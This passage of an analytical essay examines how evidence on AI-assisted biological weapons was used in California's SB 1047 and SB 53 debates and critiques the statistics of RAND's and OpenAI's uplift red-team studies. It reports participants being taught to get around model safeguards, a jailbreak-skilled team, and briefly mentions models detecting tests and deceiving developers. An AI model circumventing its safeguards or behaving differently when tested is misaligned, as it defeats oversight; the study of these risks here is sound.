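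The firm had a better argument against Wiener's claim that the bill would generate evidence. The bill then required developers to certify, under penalty of perjury, the harms their models might cause. Andreessen Horowitz predicted that lawyers would advise companies to list every conceivable risk, making the certificates less informative. It cited research finding that, beyond a certain point, financial analysts make worse decisions as companies disclose more. If developers had behaved this way, the state would have received many warnings about biological weapons and learned little about which models warranted them. The mid-August amendments removed the perjury penalty, but developers still had a broader incentive to be over-cautious in what they filed.

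### "Theoretical" harms

Chamber of Progress, the technology industry group that called the threats in SB 1047 "imagined", did not mention biological weapons. In its letter of 11 March 2024, Chamber of Progress (2024) wrote that "machines run amok, computer models spun out of control, and other nightmare scenarios" had "no basis in reality". The group also complained that developers would have to assess models before training, when nobody could know their capabilities. In *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition*, published after the Assembly vote in August, the group's policy director, Todd O'Boyle, accused legislators of acting on "science fiction fantasies". Those remarks fit fears of a runaway machine better than the possibility that a person might use a chatbot to plan an attack. Wiener told Lofgren that his bill did not focus on "Terminator" risks.

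In a letter of 27 August, eight groups, including Chamber of Progress, NetChoice, TechFreedom and the R Street Institute, asked Newsom to veto SB 1047 (R Street Institute, *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, 2024). They quoted the bill's definition of a critical harm, which includes mass casualties from CBRN weapons, and called such harms "theoretical" because there were "no real-world examples" of anyone using a foundation model to cause a mass-casualty event.

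That was correct, but ChatGPT had been available for less than two years, which is too short a time to reveal much about a rare event. Even if the chance of an AI-assisted mass-casualty attack had been as high as 5% a year, there would have been about a 90% chance of seeing none in two years. The absence of attacks is strong evidence that they are not frequent, but it is almost no evidence that they are impossible.

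The coalition's only scientific source was a ScienceDaily item about research concluding that language models cannot "learn independently or acquire new skills" and so pose no existential threat to humanity. This has little bearing on biological weapons, because a model that learns nothing after training could still explain to a malicious user what it learned during training.

The coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce referred to "speculative CBRN risks" in CalChamber's *Floor Alert*, which urged legislators to vote no. It asked whether a developer could ever reasonably release a model if it could not completely rule out a critical harm resulting from a third party's later acts. In a separate veto request, published in September by the CCIA (2024), a trade association for computer and communications companies, opponents gave the example of someone who trains a finished model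 further on CBRN data that the original developer had not used. They were arguing about who should be responsible for the harm, and they assumed that such retraining could make a model more dangerous, which is close to what supporters feared.

### The RAND and OpenAI studies in the opponents' letters

The null results that RAND and OpenAI published in January 2024 were better evidence for opponents than the absence of attacks. But the *Floor Alert* doesn't name either study, and neither do the letters from Lofgren, from Lofgren and Eshoo, from Andreessen Horowitz, from Chamber of Progress, and from the eight-member coalition.

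The closest connection was a footnote in Lofgren's letter that cited Kapoor and colleagues. They, in a footnote of their own, cited both studies for the claim that access to language models "does not significantly increase access to information" needed for a biological attack, compared with internet access. The letter itself did not mention the experiments.

The claim in that footnote is also a little stronger than a null result supports. Readers can easily take "does not significantly increase" to mean that the researchers measured the increase and found it small, when the researchers had only failed to detect one. In Lofgren's later letter, the claim became part of a general statement about "little scientific evidence", which is safer wording but omits the most relevant data.

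Opponents may have left out the studies because a null result for the chatbots of 2023 would not have answered Wiener, whose case rested on future models. Citing the experiments would also have conflicted with the argument that the science of testing was too immature to support a law, because opponents would have been relying on tests of the kind they called unreliable. The simpler explanation is that most of these letters were about liability, open models and the Californian economy, and contained only a few lines on biological evidence.

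### From SB 1047 to SB 53

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Lofgren commended him and repeated her main point, that any framework for AI risk "should be based on empirical data" (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024).

A year later, the industry was less united against SB 53. The California Assembly recorded outright opposition from Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, both of which had signed the letter calling the harms theoretical. The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and the trade group TechNet opposed the bill unless it was amended, and Anthropic supported it. SB 53 still assumed that frontier models could contribute to a catastrophe, so groups willing to accept an amended version were willing to accept a law based on that assumption. This suggests that some of the opposition to SB 1047 had less to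 do with the evidence on biological weapons than with the duties and liability the bill imposed.

In their letter to Rivas, Lofgren and Eshoo had already singled out SB 1047's new public reporting requirements as "a positive change" that would make frontier systems "and their true risks" more transparent.

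## The case for a law that makes developers disclose evidence

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he partly agreed with each side about evidence. In his veto message, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted at length a year later, he accepted Wiener's point that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" and disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. But he wrote that a Californian approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science", which was close to Lofgren's complaint about the bill.

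This debate led to a third position, that if the evidence on biological weapons is too thin to settle the argument, the state can pass a law whose main purpose is to get more of it disclosed.

### The veto message and the working group

Newsom's stated objection was to a law "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". Such an analysis would measure how models' abilities change over time. A steep enough trend could justify a law even if no existing model could help anyone make a weapon. Wiener had also argued from a trend, so on this reading Newsom's complaint was that nobody had measured it properly. He did not say how steep the trend would have to be, and the reprinted passages do not mention biological weapons.

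He also objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" if smaller, specialised ones proved as dangerous. He gave no example, but the point could matter for biology, where a small model trained on specialist data might be more useful to an attacker than a large general chatbot.

Newsom then asked three people to lead an expert group: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment. Rishi Bommasani, one of the two lead writers, had co-written the paper on open models that Lofgren cited in her footnote, and three of the group's senior advisers had also worked on it. So several people who had called the research on marginal risk insufficient in 2024 were now advising the state. Bengio, who had supported SB 1047, was one of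 the outside reviewers.

The group published a draft on 18 March 2025, received more than 60 responses, and released the final version on 17 June as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report took no position on any particular bill.

### What the California Report counts as evidence

Evidence-based policy in medicine often gives priority to randomised trials. Bommasani and colleagues thought the science of AI was too immature for that standard and defined evidence more broadly, as systematic analysis that takes account of both new research and the wider context. Their definition includes observed harm, comparisons with past technologies, modelling, simulation and adversarial testing, or red-teaming.

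Under this definition, the fact that nobody had yet used a chatbot to cause mass casualties was not a valid objection to SB 1047. As an example, the group said we do not need to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive harm.

The comparison works less well for AI and biology. Physicists can calculate the effect of a nuclear explosion from a well-tested theory. There is no such theory of how much a chatbot helps a person with a hard practical task, since that depends on what the person already knows and where people usually get stuck. The group came close to admitting this when it described current tests of AI models as "nascent and ad hoc" and noted that there were no common standards for measuring uplift, meaning how AI augments human abilities. Its broad definition covers more kinds of evidence, including null results, without making any of them stronger.

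The group relied on the *International AI Safety Report*, a review published in January 2025 by 96 experts led by Bengio, for the state of the evidence. Following the report, they sorted risks into two classes. Scams, sexual images made without consent, bias and privacy violations had clear evidence of harm, while AI-enabled biological attacks, hacking and loss of control had "unclear but growing evidence". Lofgren had made nearly the same distinction, between demonstrable and hypothetical harms, but the group drew a different conclusion from it.

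The group also adopted the review's idea of an evidence dilemma. Measures taken early, on limited evidence, "might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary", but waiting for stronger evidence "could leave society unprepared or even make mitigation impossible" if abilities jump suddenly. The group responded with "evidence-generating" policy, meaning rules that make companies publish what they know, give outside researchers access to models, and collect reports of things that go wrong.

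The argument for a disclosure law is that developers know more than anyone else about what their models can do, but do not always have a reason to publish it. The group recalled that tobacco companies had suppressed research on smoking, though it added that it was not accusing AI companies of the same motives. A duty to publish would burden developers much less than a ban on release, so the state would lose little if the danger turned out to be small, and legislators would find out sooner if it were real.

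Wiener had also said that SB 1047 would produce evidence, but that bill tied the evidence to a prohibition, so companies would have been reporting facts that could stop a release. Requiring disclosure without the prohibition removes much of the opponents' objection about cost. Whether readers can use the published material to distinguish a real danger from an imagined one still depends on which tests the developers choose to run.

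### The sentence about novices

In the final version's strongest link to biological weapons, Bommasani and colleagues wrote that evidence of foundation models contributing to CBRN "weapons risks for novices" (risks from novices who use the models) had grown "even since the release of the draft". They added that companies' own reporting revealed "concerning capability jumps".

The sentence has no note, but the rest of that paragraph and the next one support it with six documents on these risks: two system cards each from OpenAI and Anthropic, a similar card from Google, and the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of exam-style questions written by outside researchers.

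| Document | Date | Kind of evidence | What the working group took from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI system card | Late February 2025 | Developer's own rating | "Medium" CBRN risk |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet system card (Anthropic) | Late February 2025 | Developer's forecast | The next model might well need stronger safeguards against CBRN misuse |
| o3 and o4-mini system card (OpenAI) | April 2025 | Developer's judgement and forecast | Models were close to meaningfully helping novices with known biological threats |
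| Claude Opus 4 system card (Anthropic) | May 2025 | Developer's precaution and tests | Anthropic had added the stronger safeguards |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro model card (Google) | 2025 | Developer's early warning | A later version might reach a threshold for cyberattacks |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 2025 | Benchmark | OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists |

Not all of this shows growth since March. The two February cards came out before the draft. OpenAI began its April passage, the only one in the table that covers novices and biology together, by saying that it was repeating the system card for deep research, a product it released in February. Its judgement that its models were "on the cusp" therefore also predates the draft, although the forecast that they would cross the line "in the near future" was still worth knowing. The Google card does not belong under CBRN, since the threshold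 that the group quoted from it concerns "high impact cyber attacks".

The remaining evidence is the benchmark and Anthropic's decision about Claude Opus 4. The benchmark compares a model with specialists on written questions and does not include novices. Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The Report's sentence about this has a stray negative that nearly reverses its meaning. The group also wrote that Claude Opus 4 had helped users find biological knowledge that has both peaceful and harmful uses, but did not say how well those users would have done with a search engine.

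So there was something new, and "has grown" is a fair description if a developer's caution counts as evidence. But the group reported only the companies' judgements, not any trials behind them. It reported no measured uplift for novices in these paragraphs, and it did not mention the RAND and OpenAI experiments of January 2024. These omissions fit poorly with its own advice, a page earlier, that policymakers should "center their calculus around the marginal risk".

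The group listed its changes from the March draft at the end of the final version. Some commenters had said that the draft's account of the risks was out of date, so the group added several paragraphs on new empirical evidence. It kept biological attacks in the class with "unclear but growing evidence", and the final version still describes the evidence for that whole class as inconclusive.

### How the SB 53 debate used the Report

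Few of the people who relied on the Report that summer repeated both its reference to growing evidence and its word "unclear". In a statement for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's hearing of 16 July 2025, Wiener said that the Report had "emphasized the growing evidence" for severe harms such as biological attacks, but he left out "unclear". The Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) included the same statement in a summary for senators before their final vote. The sponsors' letter, printed later in that summary, did include the word. The sponsors described biological attacks, hacking and loss of control as risks that the bill "aims to address and gather more evidence about", which is probably the plainest statement of the third position in the debate.

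The committee's staff gave more prominence to the warning about acting early or late, putting it on the first page of their July analysis as a response to critics who thought the evidence too limited for regulation. This is an odd reply, because the half of the warning about acting early supports the critics' position. Senate staff paraphrased the warning more evenly, but they described the danger of acting early as "stifling innovation", whereas the international experts had written about measures that might not work or might not be needed.

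The Assembly staff also asked whether there was "an evidentiary basis to believe that such harms could occur", a question the 2024 committees had mostly skipped. They quoted the working group's advice on marginal risk and answered that a search engine might point someone to information about dangerous pathogens, while a frontier model can combine that information and guide a user in making a previously unknown pathogen. They gave no source for this claim, which goes further than the developers' own claims, since OpenAI's card described helping novices with *known* threats.

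As evidence on biological weapons, the staff cited the 2023 MIT classroom exercise, which had not measured uplift and had used chatbots that were by then two years old. They acknowledged that the danger existed "at least in theory". They repeated the passage almost unchanged in their September analysis, and cited neither the sentence about novices nor any controlled study.

Nobody quoted the sentence or the warning at the hearing on 11 September, according to the transcript published by CalMatters. Diane Dixon, the committee's vice chair, came closest to asking for evidence when she asked what worst scenario the bill was meant to prevent. Wiener listed nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological weapons, then attacks on banks and the electric grid, and said these concerns had "sort of come out from the labs". Dixon did not ask what the labs had found. The committee passed the bill 12 to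 1.

The following week, Senator Scott Wiener's office quoted the sentence about novices in a press release headed *What They Are Saying*, as proof that leading companies and researchers acknowledged increasing risks of catastrophic damage. The office inserted "[including OpenAI and Anthropic]" into the next sentence, which was about the companies' own reporting. The addition was accurate and useful, because it told readers whose word they were being asked to take. By then both houses had voted, and only Newsom still had a decision to make.

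### What SB 53 requires

The law's main duties fall on large frontier developers, the companies that meet both the computing and revenue tests. Each must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk. According to the September analysis, the framework must cover, among other things, the company's capability thresholds (the levels of dangerous ability at which it has said it will add safeguards), its use of outside testers, its protection of model weights and its handling of models it uses only in-house. The company must follow the framework, review it every year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

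When the company releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarizes its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card with this information is enough. Companies may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger public safety or national security, but they must describe what they removed and why. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold have to publish only basic facts, such as the model's release date and intended uses.

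Some information goes only to the state. Large developers send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of in-house models, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who work on such risks from retaliation if they report a substantial danger to the authorities. It also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made reasonably and in good faith.

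The bill does not require developers to test for biological uplift or specify how they should do it. The committee's staff wrote that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires companies to explain "whether and how" they assess the risks.

SB 53 leaves out most of the provisions that made SB 1047 a regulation of models. It does not ban the release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk, require developers to be able to shut a model down, create a state board to oversee developers, or require outside audits. It caps penalties at $1 million per violation, a tenth of the maximum for a first violation of SB 1047 involving a model with $100 million in computing costs. Wiener's office stressed that the law creates no new liability for harm.

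Some of the provisions lost between July and September 2025 bore directly on the quality of the evidence:

| Subject | SB 53 in July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Outside testers | Publish how much access they had, whether they were independent and what limits they worked under | Publish the extent of their involvement |
| Repeatability | Say how far outsiders could reproduce the assessments | No such duty |
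| Assessments of in-house models | Published | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable only if someone is killed or injured |
| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees only |
| Casualties that define a catastrophe | More than 100 | More than 50 |

Only the change in the last row widened the law. The final round of amendments removed the audits. Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, told the September hearing that those amendments came out of negotiations with stakeholders and Newsom's administration. The hearing record does not show whether the administration asked for the audits to be removed. Still, Newsom had insisted on empirical evidence, and he signed a version with fewer means of checking it.

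### Objections to the law

The committee's staff identified several weaknesses in SB 53. They called its enforcement "much more lenient" than SB 1047's, and noted that the dropped audit requirement had matched the working group's emphasis on independent evaluation. They also compared SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act, which was then awaiting the governor's decision and set a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation.

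The staff pointed out that removing contractors from the whistleblower protections leaves red-teamers and auditors unprotected. This could matter more for biological weapons than for other risks, because the people who can judge whether a model's advice would work are often outside specialists hired for the test.

Industry groups argued that the law covered the wrong companies. CalChamber and two trade associations wrote that small firms can also build powerful models, and they quoted the working group, which had given the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example and advised against thresholds based on a developer's size. The advice was sound, since a developer's revenue seems unlikely to indicate how useful its model would be to a bioweapons novice. But this objection is a reason to broaden the law, and the same groups wanted lighter penalties and fewer reports.

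A deeper problem is that the law depends on companies' own accounts. The working group's slogan was "trust but verify", but SB 53 as enacted relies more on trust than on verification. Bommasani and colleagues noted that models can often detect when they are being tested, so a company may honestly report a result that is too low. They also noted that few companies complied with a New York AI rule that let them decide for themselves whether it applied to them.

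SB 53 treats both a developer's statement that it cannot rule out a risk and a positive result from a controlled trial as compliance, though the trial result can be much stronger evidence. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that a legislator thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model gives novices substantial help with a biological weapon. If a cautious company would say it cannot rule this out in 90% of the cases where the help is real and 60% of the cases where it is not, its statement should raise the legislator's estimate only to about 27%. A positive result from a controlled trial with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate should instead raise the estimate from 20% to 80%.

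Defenders reasonably answer that voluntary practice can get worse. In its letter of support, Anthropic wrote that it and many other developers already followed the practices in the bill, but that without a law, laboratories might "dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. This claim is easier to believe than some of what supporters said when the bill passed. In Senator Scott Wiener's release, the head of the AI company Elicit predicted that SB 53 would "help give us all the evidence we need". If Anthropic was right that companies were already publishing this material, the law's main contribution would be to stop them from publishing less.

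### What the disclosures have shown so far

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and by October it had produced no official finding about biological risk that was due for public release. The state's first summaries of incident reports and whistleblower complaints are due on 1 January 2027, as is the Department of Technology's first advice on whether the law covers the right models. The quarterly summaries on in-house models are exempt from public-records requests.

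In the meantime, the public has to rely on what the developers publish. A system card satisfies SB 53's duty to publish a transparency report, and the leading companies had been issuing system cards for years, so there is no separate body of SB 53 evidence to examine. A biological risk assessment in a 2026 system card may be there because of the law, or the company may have included it anyway. Comparing a company's successive cards could show changes in what it discloses, but the companies also changed their models and tests over the same months, so it would be hard to attribute any difference to the law.

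The summaries due in January may add little on this subject. The law defines critical safety incidents mostly as events in which harm has already happened. The exception is a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Committee staff gave the discovery that a model had helped to develop a bioweapon as an example of something companies must report, but it is doubtful that the definition covers this unless someone has been hurt. A failed attempt by a novice, with a record of where the model helped and where it did not, would be some of the best evidence possible, and a company could lawfully keep it to itself. If the first summary contains no biological incidents, readers will learn about as little from that as they did from the absence of attacks in 2024.

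## What the RAND red-team study could show

RAND published *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* on 25 January 2024, before California's debate began. In it, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) reported that teams planning a biological attack with a language model wrote plans about as good as those of teams with only the internet. Opponents of SB 1047 hardly used the study.

### Cells, scenarios and judges

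Mouton and colleagues tested whether the language models of summer 2023 made it easier for a non-state group to plan a biological attack than the internet already did. They put participants into teams of three, called cells, each meant to include a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone who knew language models. Of the 45 participants, 27 worked at RAND and 18 at Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm. All the cells had research experience, but some members knew little about past biological attacks.

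Each of the twelve cells played a malicious group in one of four scenarios: a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a terrorist faction trying to destabilise a region, or a private military company helping to prepare a conventional war. In each scenario, one cell had only the internet, one had the internet and a model RAND called LLM A, and one had the internet and LLM B. RAND assigned the cells at random and did not identify the models.

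The cells had seven weeks, and no member could spend more than 80 hours on the task. They had to use English-language sources and stay off the dark web. Every cell received a short guide to working with an AI assistant, including ways to get around its safeguards. At the end, each cell handed in a written plan.

Eight experts judged the plans, four for biological feasibility and four for operational feasibility, on a scale from 1 (catastrophic flaws) to 9 (flawless). A score of 7 or more counted as satisfactory. The judges first scored each plan privately. At a two-day meeting, the lowest and highest scorers then explained their reasons before everyone scored again. Four of the eight came from RAND or Gryphon, the organisations that had supplied the participants.

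RAND combined the operations and biology scores into one viability score by taking their geometric mean, the square root of their product. An attack needs both parts to work, and the geometric mean penalises a plan that is good at only one. For example, one LLM A cell scored 4.50 for operations and 1.25 for biology. Its viability score was 2.37, while an ordinary average would have been 2.88.

RAND also ran three extra cells whose members had different backgrounds, for a total of 15 cells and 45 people, but the main comparison leaves these cells out. The judges scored plans rather than people, so the main test had 12 data points. Later summaries are less clear about these numbers. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of such studies, gives the sample size as 45, the number of people. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026)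 lists 15 cells next to a p-value that RAND calculated from 12.

### The scores

| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight cells with a model averaged 3.30, which is 0.22 points below the internet-only cells. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that if the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. The LLM A cells scored 0.12 points above the internet-only cells (p = 0.87) and the LLM B cells 0.56 points below them (p = 0.25). *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* describes all the studies that used an internet baseline as finding a "non-significant increase in risk". That gets the direction wrong for the RAND study, where the cells with a model scored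 lower on average.

None of the twelve plans was workable. The best scored 5.11, which on RAND's scale means a plan with several modest flaws, and most scored below 4.

The scores vary much more within each column than between the columns. The four LLM A cells ranged from 2.37 to 5.11, and Mouton and colleagues thought that the members' skills and approach probably mattered much more than access to a model. In the fourth scenario, one internet-only cell spent the first page of its plan disputing the scenario's premise and got the lowest score in its group. Leaving out that scenario widens the gap against the models from 0.22 to 0.57 points, so one uncooperative team could change the main result by more than a factor of two.

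The strongest hint of help came from the operational scores, where the LLM A cells scored 0.88 points higher than the internet-only cells (p = 0.14). They scored 0.50 points lower on biology (p = 0.68). The researchers reviewed the chat logs but could not establish that the operational gain came from anything the model supplied.

The logs and debriefings help explain the null result. LLM A refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to searching the web. One of its cells said that the model "just saves time" and had nothing that wasn't in the literature. LLM B answered more readily, but in small pieces that users had to check. The LLM B cell in the first scenario said it had got the information it needed, but it received the lowest score of the twelve. That mismatch is a reason for caution about the 2023 exercises that had no comparison group, in which participants came away with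 answers that looked useful.

The scores could also miss the kind of time saving the comment mentions. RAND capped everyone's hours and scored the finished plan. If a model helped a cell produce the same plan in half the time, and the cell did not use the spare hours to improve it, the viability score would not change. That saving could still have counted under SB 1047's original "significantly more difficult" test.

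### How large an effect the study could detect

A standard formula gives the smallest true difference that a two-group study will detect 80% of the time at the usual 5% significance level. In units of the standard deviation, the typical spread of scores within a group, it is

(1.96 + 0.84) × √(1/4 + 1/8) ≈ 1.7.

In the formula, 1.96 is the threshold for statistical significance, 0.84 is the margin needed to reach that threshold four times out of five, and 4 and 8 are the numbers of cells in the two groups. The formula assumes large groups, and with only twelve cells, the small-sample calculation raises the answer to about 1.9 standard deviations.

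The spread within RAND's two groups was about 0.9 points, so the study could reliably detect only a benefit of at least roughly 1.5 to 1.7 points. For a benefit that large, the average plan from a model-assisted cell would have had to be about as good as the best plan from any of the twelve cells. Comparing one model's four cells with the four internet-only cells is weaker still, and could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 2.4 standard deviations.

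Mouton and colleagues wrote that their sample could have detected a change of "approximately 1.0". The published scores imply that the standard error of the gap is about 0.46 points, and that an observed gap would have needed to be about 1.03 points to count as significant. If a model's true benefit were one point, the observed gap would fall short of that threshold about half the time by chance. RAND's figure is therefore the size of benefit that the study had roughly an even chance of detecting.

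RAND also estimated that a sample ten times larger could detect a difference of 0.22 points, but that figure looks too low. On the published scores, a gap of that size would be just significant with about 16 times as many cells. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 33 times as many, or nearly 400 cells. With three people per cell working up to 80 hours each, 400 cells would take up to 96,000 hours of work. A study aimed at detecting a half-point benefit would need about 80 cells. The 2026 trial described in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* had 527 red teams, so studies of these sizes are feasible.

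Once the results are known, the 95% confidence interval is more useful than the study's power. For the models' effect on plan scores, it runs from 1.25 points worse to 0.8 points better. Because plans made with the models scored lower on average, the data count against a large average benefit more strongly than the power calculation suggests. Even a 0.8-point gain would have raised the average plan only to about 4.3, well short of satisfactory.

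An average may be the wrong measure, though, when the concern is a rare successful attack. If every model-assisted cell had a 31% chance of writing a workable plan, all eight would still fail about one time in twenty. The true chance was probably much lower, since the best of these cells scored almost two points below satisfactory, but eight failures are too few to show that it was tiny.

Some researchers think these calculations miss the purpose of such studies. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a trial of a laboratory protocol with volunteers, concludes that formal hypothesis testing "does not make sense" for uplift studies. It argues that nobody was using the results for a yes-or-no decision, so researchers should describe how AI changes what people do. By that standard, RAND's logs and debriefings are more valuable than its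 p-values. However, the positive safety determination in SB 1047's early text was a yes-or-no decision, so a study's power would have mattered a great deal there.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models. It accepts that cost may force evaluators to run small studies and that these can still be valuable, but it asks evaluators not to overstate the results.

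### The three extra cells

All three extra cells worked on the third scenario with a model. RAND called two of them crimson cells. Their members had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, which makes them the nearest thing in the study to novices. The cell with LLM A scored 2.12 and the one with LLM B scored 1.25, the third-lowest and lowest results of all 15. (The separate biology and operations scores that RAND printed for the second cell imply 1.94 instead of 1.25, but it comes last either way.)

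These scores show that a chatbot did not turn two inexperienced teams into competent planners. They can't show whether the chatbot helped, because RAND had no crimson cell that used only the internet. A team that scored 2 with a model might have scored 1 without it. Mouton and colleagues acknowledged this and said that novices were not their main concern, but novices mattered most in the debate over SB 53 a year later.

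RAND added the third team, the black cell, after noticing that the other teams were struggling to get useful answers. Its members were skilled at jailbreaking, or getting a model to ignore its safeguards, but had no biological or operational background. They scored 5.24, the highest score of any team.

There are two reasons to doubt that this result shows a model becomes dangerous in skilled hands. First, the black cell finished late, so only four judges scored its plan, without the meeting that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. A similar reduction would have put the cell at about 4.7, behind the best of the twelve. Second, based on the logs and interviews, the cell's result seems to have come from its members' careful reading of the scientific literature, with little contribution from the model or their jailbreaking skill.

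In the comments on Lizka's (2024) Effective Altruism Forum post, *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism*, Jeff Kaufman offered two explanations for the result. People who are good at jailbreaking may also be good at thinking creatively about causing harm, or the score may just reflect who happened to be in the cell. One team's result is not enough to distinguish between these explanations, or to rule out that the model helped the team in ways its members did not notice.

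### From "could assist" to "do not increase"

RAND had published a preliminary report on the same project on 16 October 2023. According to the summary in Longterm Wiki's *The AI and Biological Weapons Threat*, the models had not given explicit instructions for making a weapon but had offered guidance that could help someone plan an attack, such as advice on choosing and acquiring an agent. RAND told newsletter subscribers in *Could AI Be Misused to Plan Biological Attacks?* (2023) that it "remains to be seen" whether this was worse than what people could already find online.

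The January report included many of the same kinds of output, which Mouton and colleagues now called "unfortunate" but not harmful, because they mostly matched public information. Their assessment changed because they had added a baseline that let them compare the outputs with what was already on the internet, not because the models had become safer. Anyone who had read only the October report would have thought the risk was greater than the finished study supported.

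RAND's public account then overstated the result in the other direction. In *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), RAND told subscribers that the study suggests today's models "do not increase the operational risk" of an attack by a non-state actor. Mouton and colleagues were more careful in the report's closing paragraphs, where they wrote that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk" and that, within the limits of their method, they had found no substantial advantage from a model.

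The RAND researchers also made a claim in their summary that is hard to defend. They concluded that planning a biological attack lay beyond the models' "capability frontier", meaning the range of tasks the models could help with. But the internet-only cells failed too, so the lack of workable plans mainly shows that the task was hard for three people with 80 hours each. A model that helped a little would probably have produced the same scores. The researchers listed two other possible reasons for the null result, either of which could hide a real effect: the participants may not have been able to imitate real attackers, and the design may have kept them from developing a realistic plan.

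The RAND report cites some outside support for the view that biological attacks are difficult whatever tools the attackers use. A terrorism database lists 36 biological attacks among 209,706 attacks over 50 years, and the median death toll of those 36 was zero. (RAND printed the share as 0.0001 percent, but it is about 0.02 percent.) These figures are useful background on the baseline risk, but nearly all of the attacks happened before chatbots existed.

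### Walsh's criticisms

Walsh (2024), in a March article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, objected to RAND's public conclusion that language models do not increase the risk of an attack. His strongest criticism is that the study covered only planning. RAND did not ask anyone to obtain materials or do laboratory work, and Mouton and colleagues expected those stages to be harder than planning. If they are right, a model might be useless at those stages or might matter most there.

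Walsh also wrote that with many more participants, the same differences in score could have been statistically significant. This is true of the RAND study, but it does not support those who worried about the models, because the result would have been significant evidence that the models made plans worse. A larger sample would still have been useful, because it would have narrowed the range of possible effects and might have revealed a benefit that the twelve cells missed by chance.

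He thought that turning plans into numbers lost information, since two plans can fail for different reasons and those reasons could suggest ways to stop an attacker. Mouton and colleagues said something similar about their own scoring and proposed dividing its two criteria into smaller ones.

Walsh also criticised RAND for not naming the models. RAND did not want readers to draw conclusions about particular products, but withholding the names made the result harder to use, especially for legislators, because nobody outside the project could tell how close LLM A and LLM B were to the best models of the time. Walsh did think the four open-ended scenarios made the findings easier to generalise than a single scenario would have.

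### What a legislator could take from it

The study supports the claim that two language models from 2023, with their safeguards on, gave no measurable help to teams of researchers planning an attack. Any average benefit was probably less than about one point on a nine-point scale. The study does not show that the models gave no help, and it has no bearing on laboratory work. It also does not cover later models, which RAND has since addressed in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025).

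The RAND study also did not test models that had been retrained or stripped of their safeguards, and Mouton and colleagues warned that future versions of such models might be both more capable and less restricted. In a comment on Lizka's post, Chris Leong raised the same limitation for models with public weights, since an attacker could remove the safeguards instead of working around them. Another commenter, aogara, agreed that RAND should have included unfiltered models but doubted that they would have changed the results much, because the black cell was good at jailbreaking and still relied on the literature. That is a reasonable guess about the models of 2023, but RAND had no data on modified models, which SB 1047 also covered.

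## What OpenAI's early-warning evaluation could show

On 31 January 2024, six days after RAND's report, OpenAI published a larger experiment on its own model, GPT-4. The paper, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, presents the method as a possible "tripwire", a test that would signal when a model warrants caution and further study. OpenAI's participants did better with a chatbot, whereas RAND's teams had done slightly worse on average. The dispute is over whether the improvement was real and whether it was large enough to matter.

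### A hundred people and five tasks

OpenAI recruited 50 biology experts with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use GPT-4 as well, which made four arms of 25 people.

The experts used a research-only version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the standard version with its safeguards. OpenAI allowed only vetted experts to use the unrestricted version, at a secure site where staff confiscated their phones. The students spent a fair amount of time trying to get around the safeguards. By OpenAI's broadest count, about 10% of their conversations included a refusal, compared with about 1% of the experts'.

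Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm that had also worked on the RAND study, wrote five tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat: ideation, acquisition, magnification (producing more of the agent), formulation (preparing it for use) and release. Each participant did all five in random order in a supervised session of up to five hours, typically finishing in about three. Each task involved a different agent and process so that nobody could combine the answers into a plan for one weapon.

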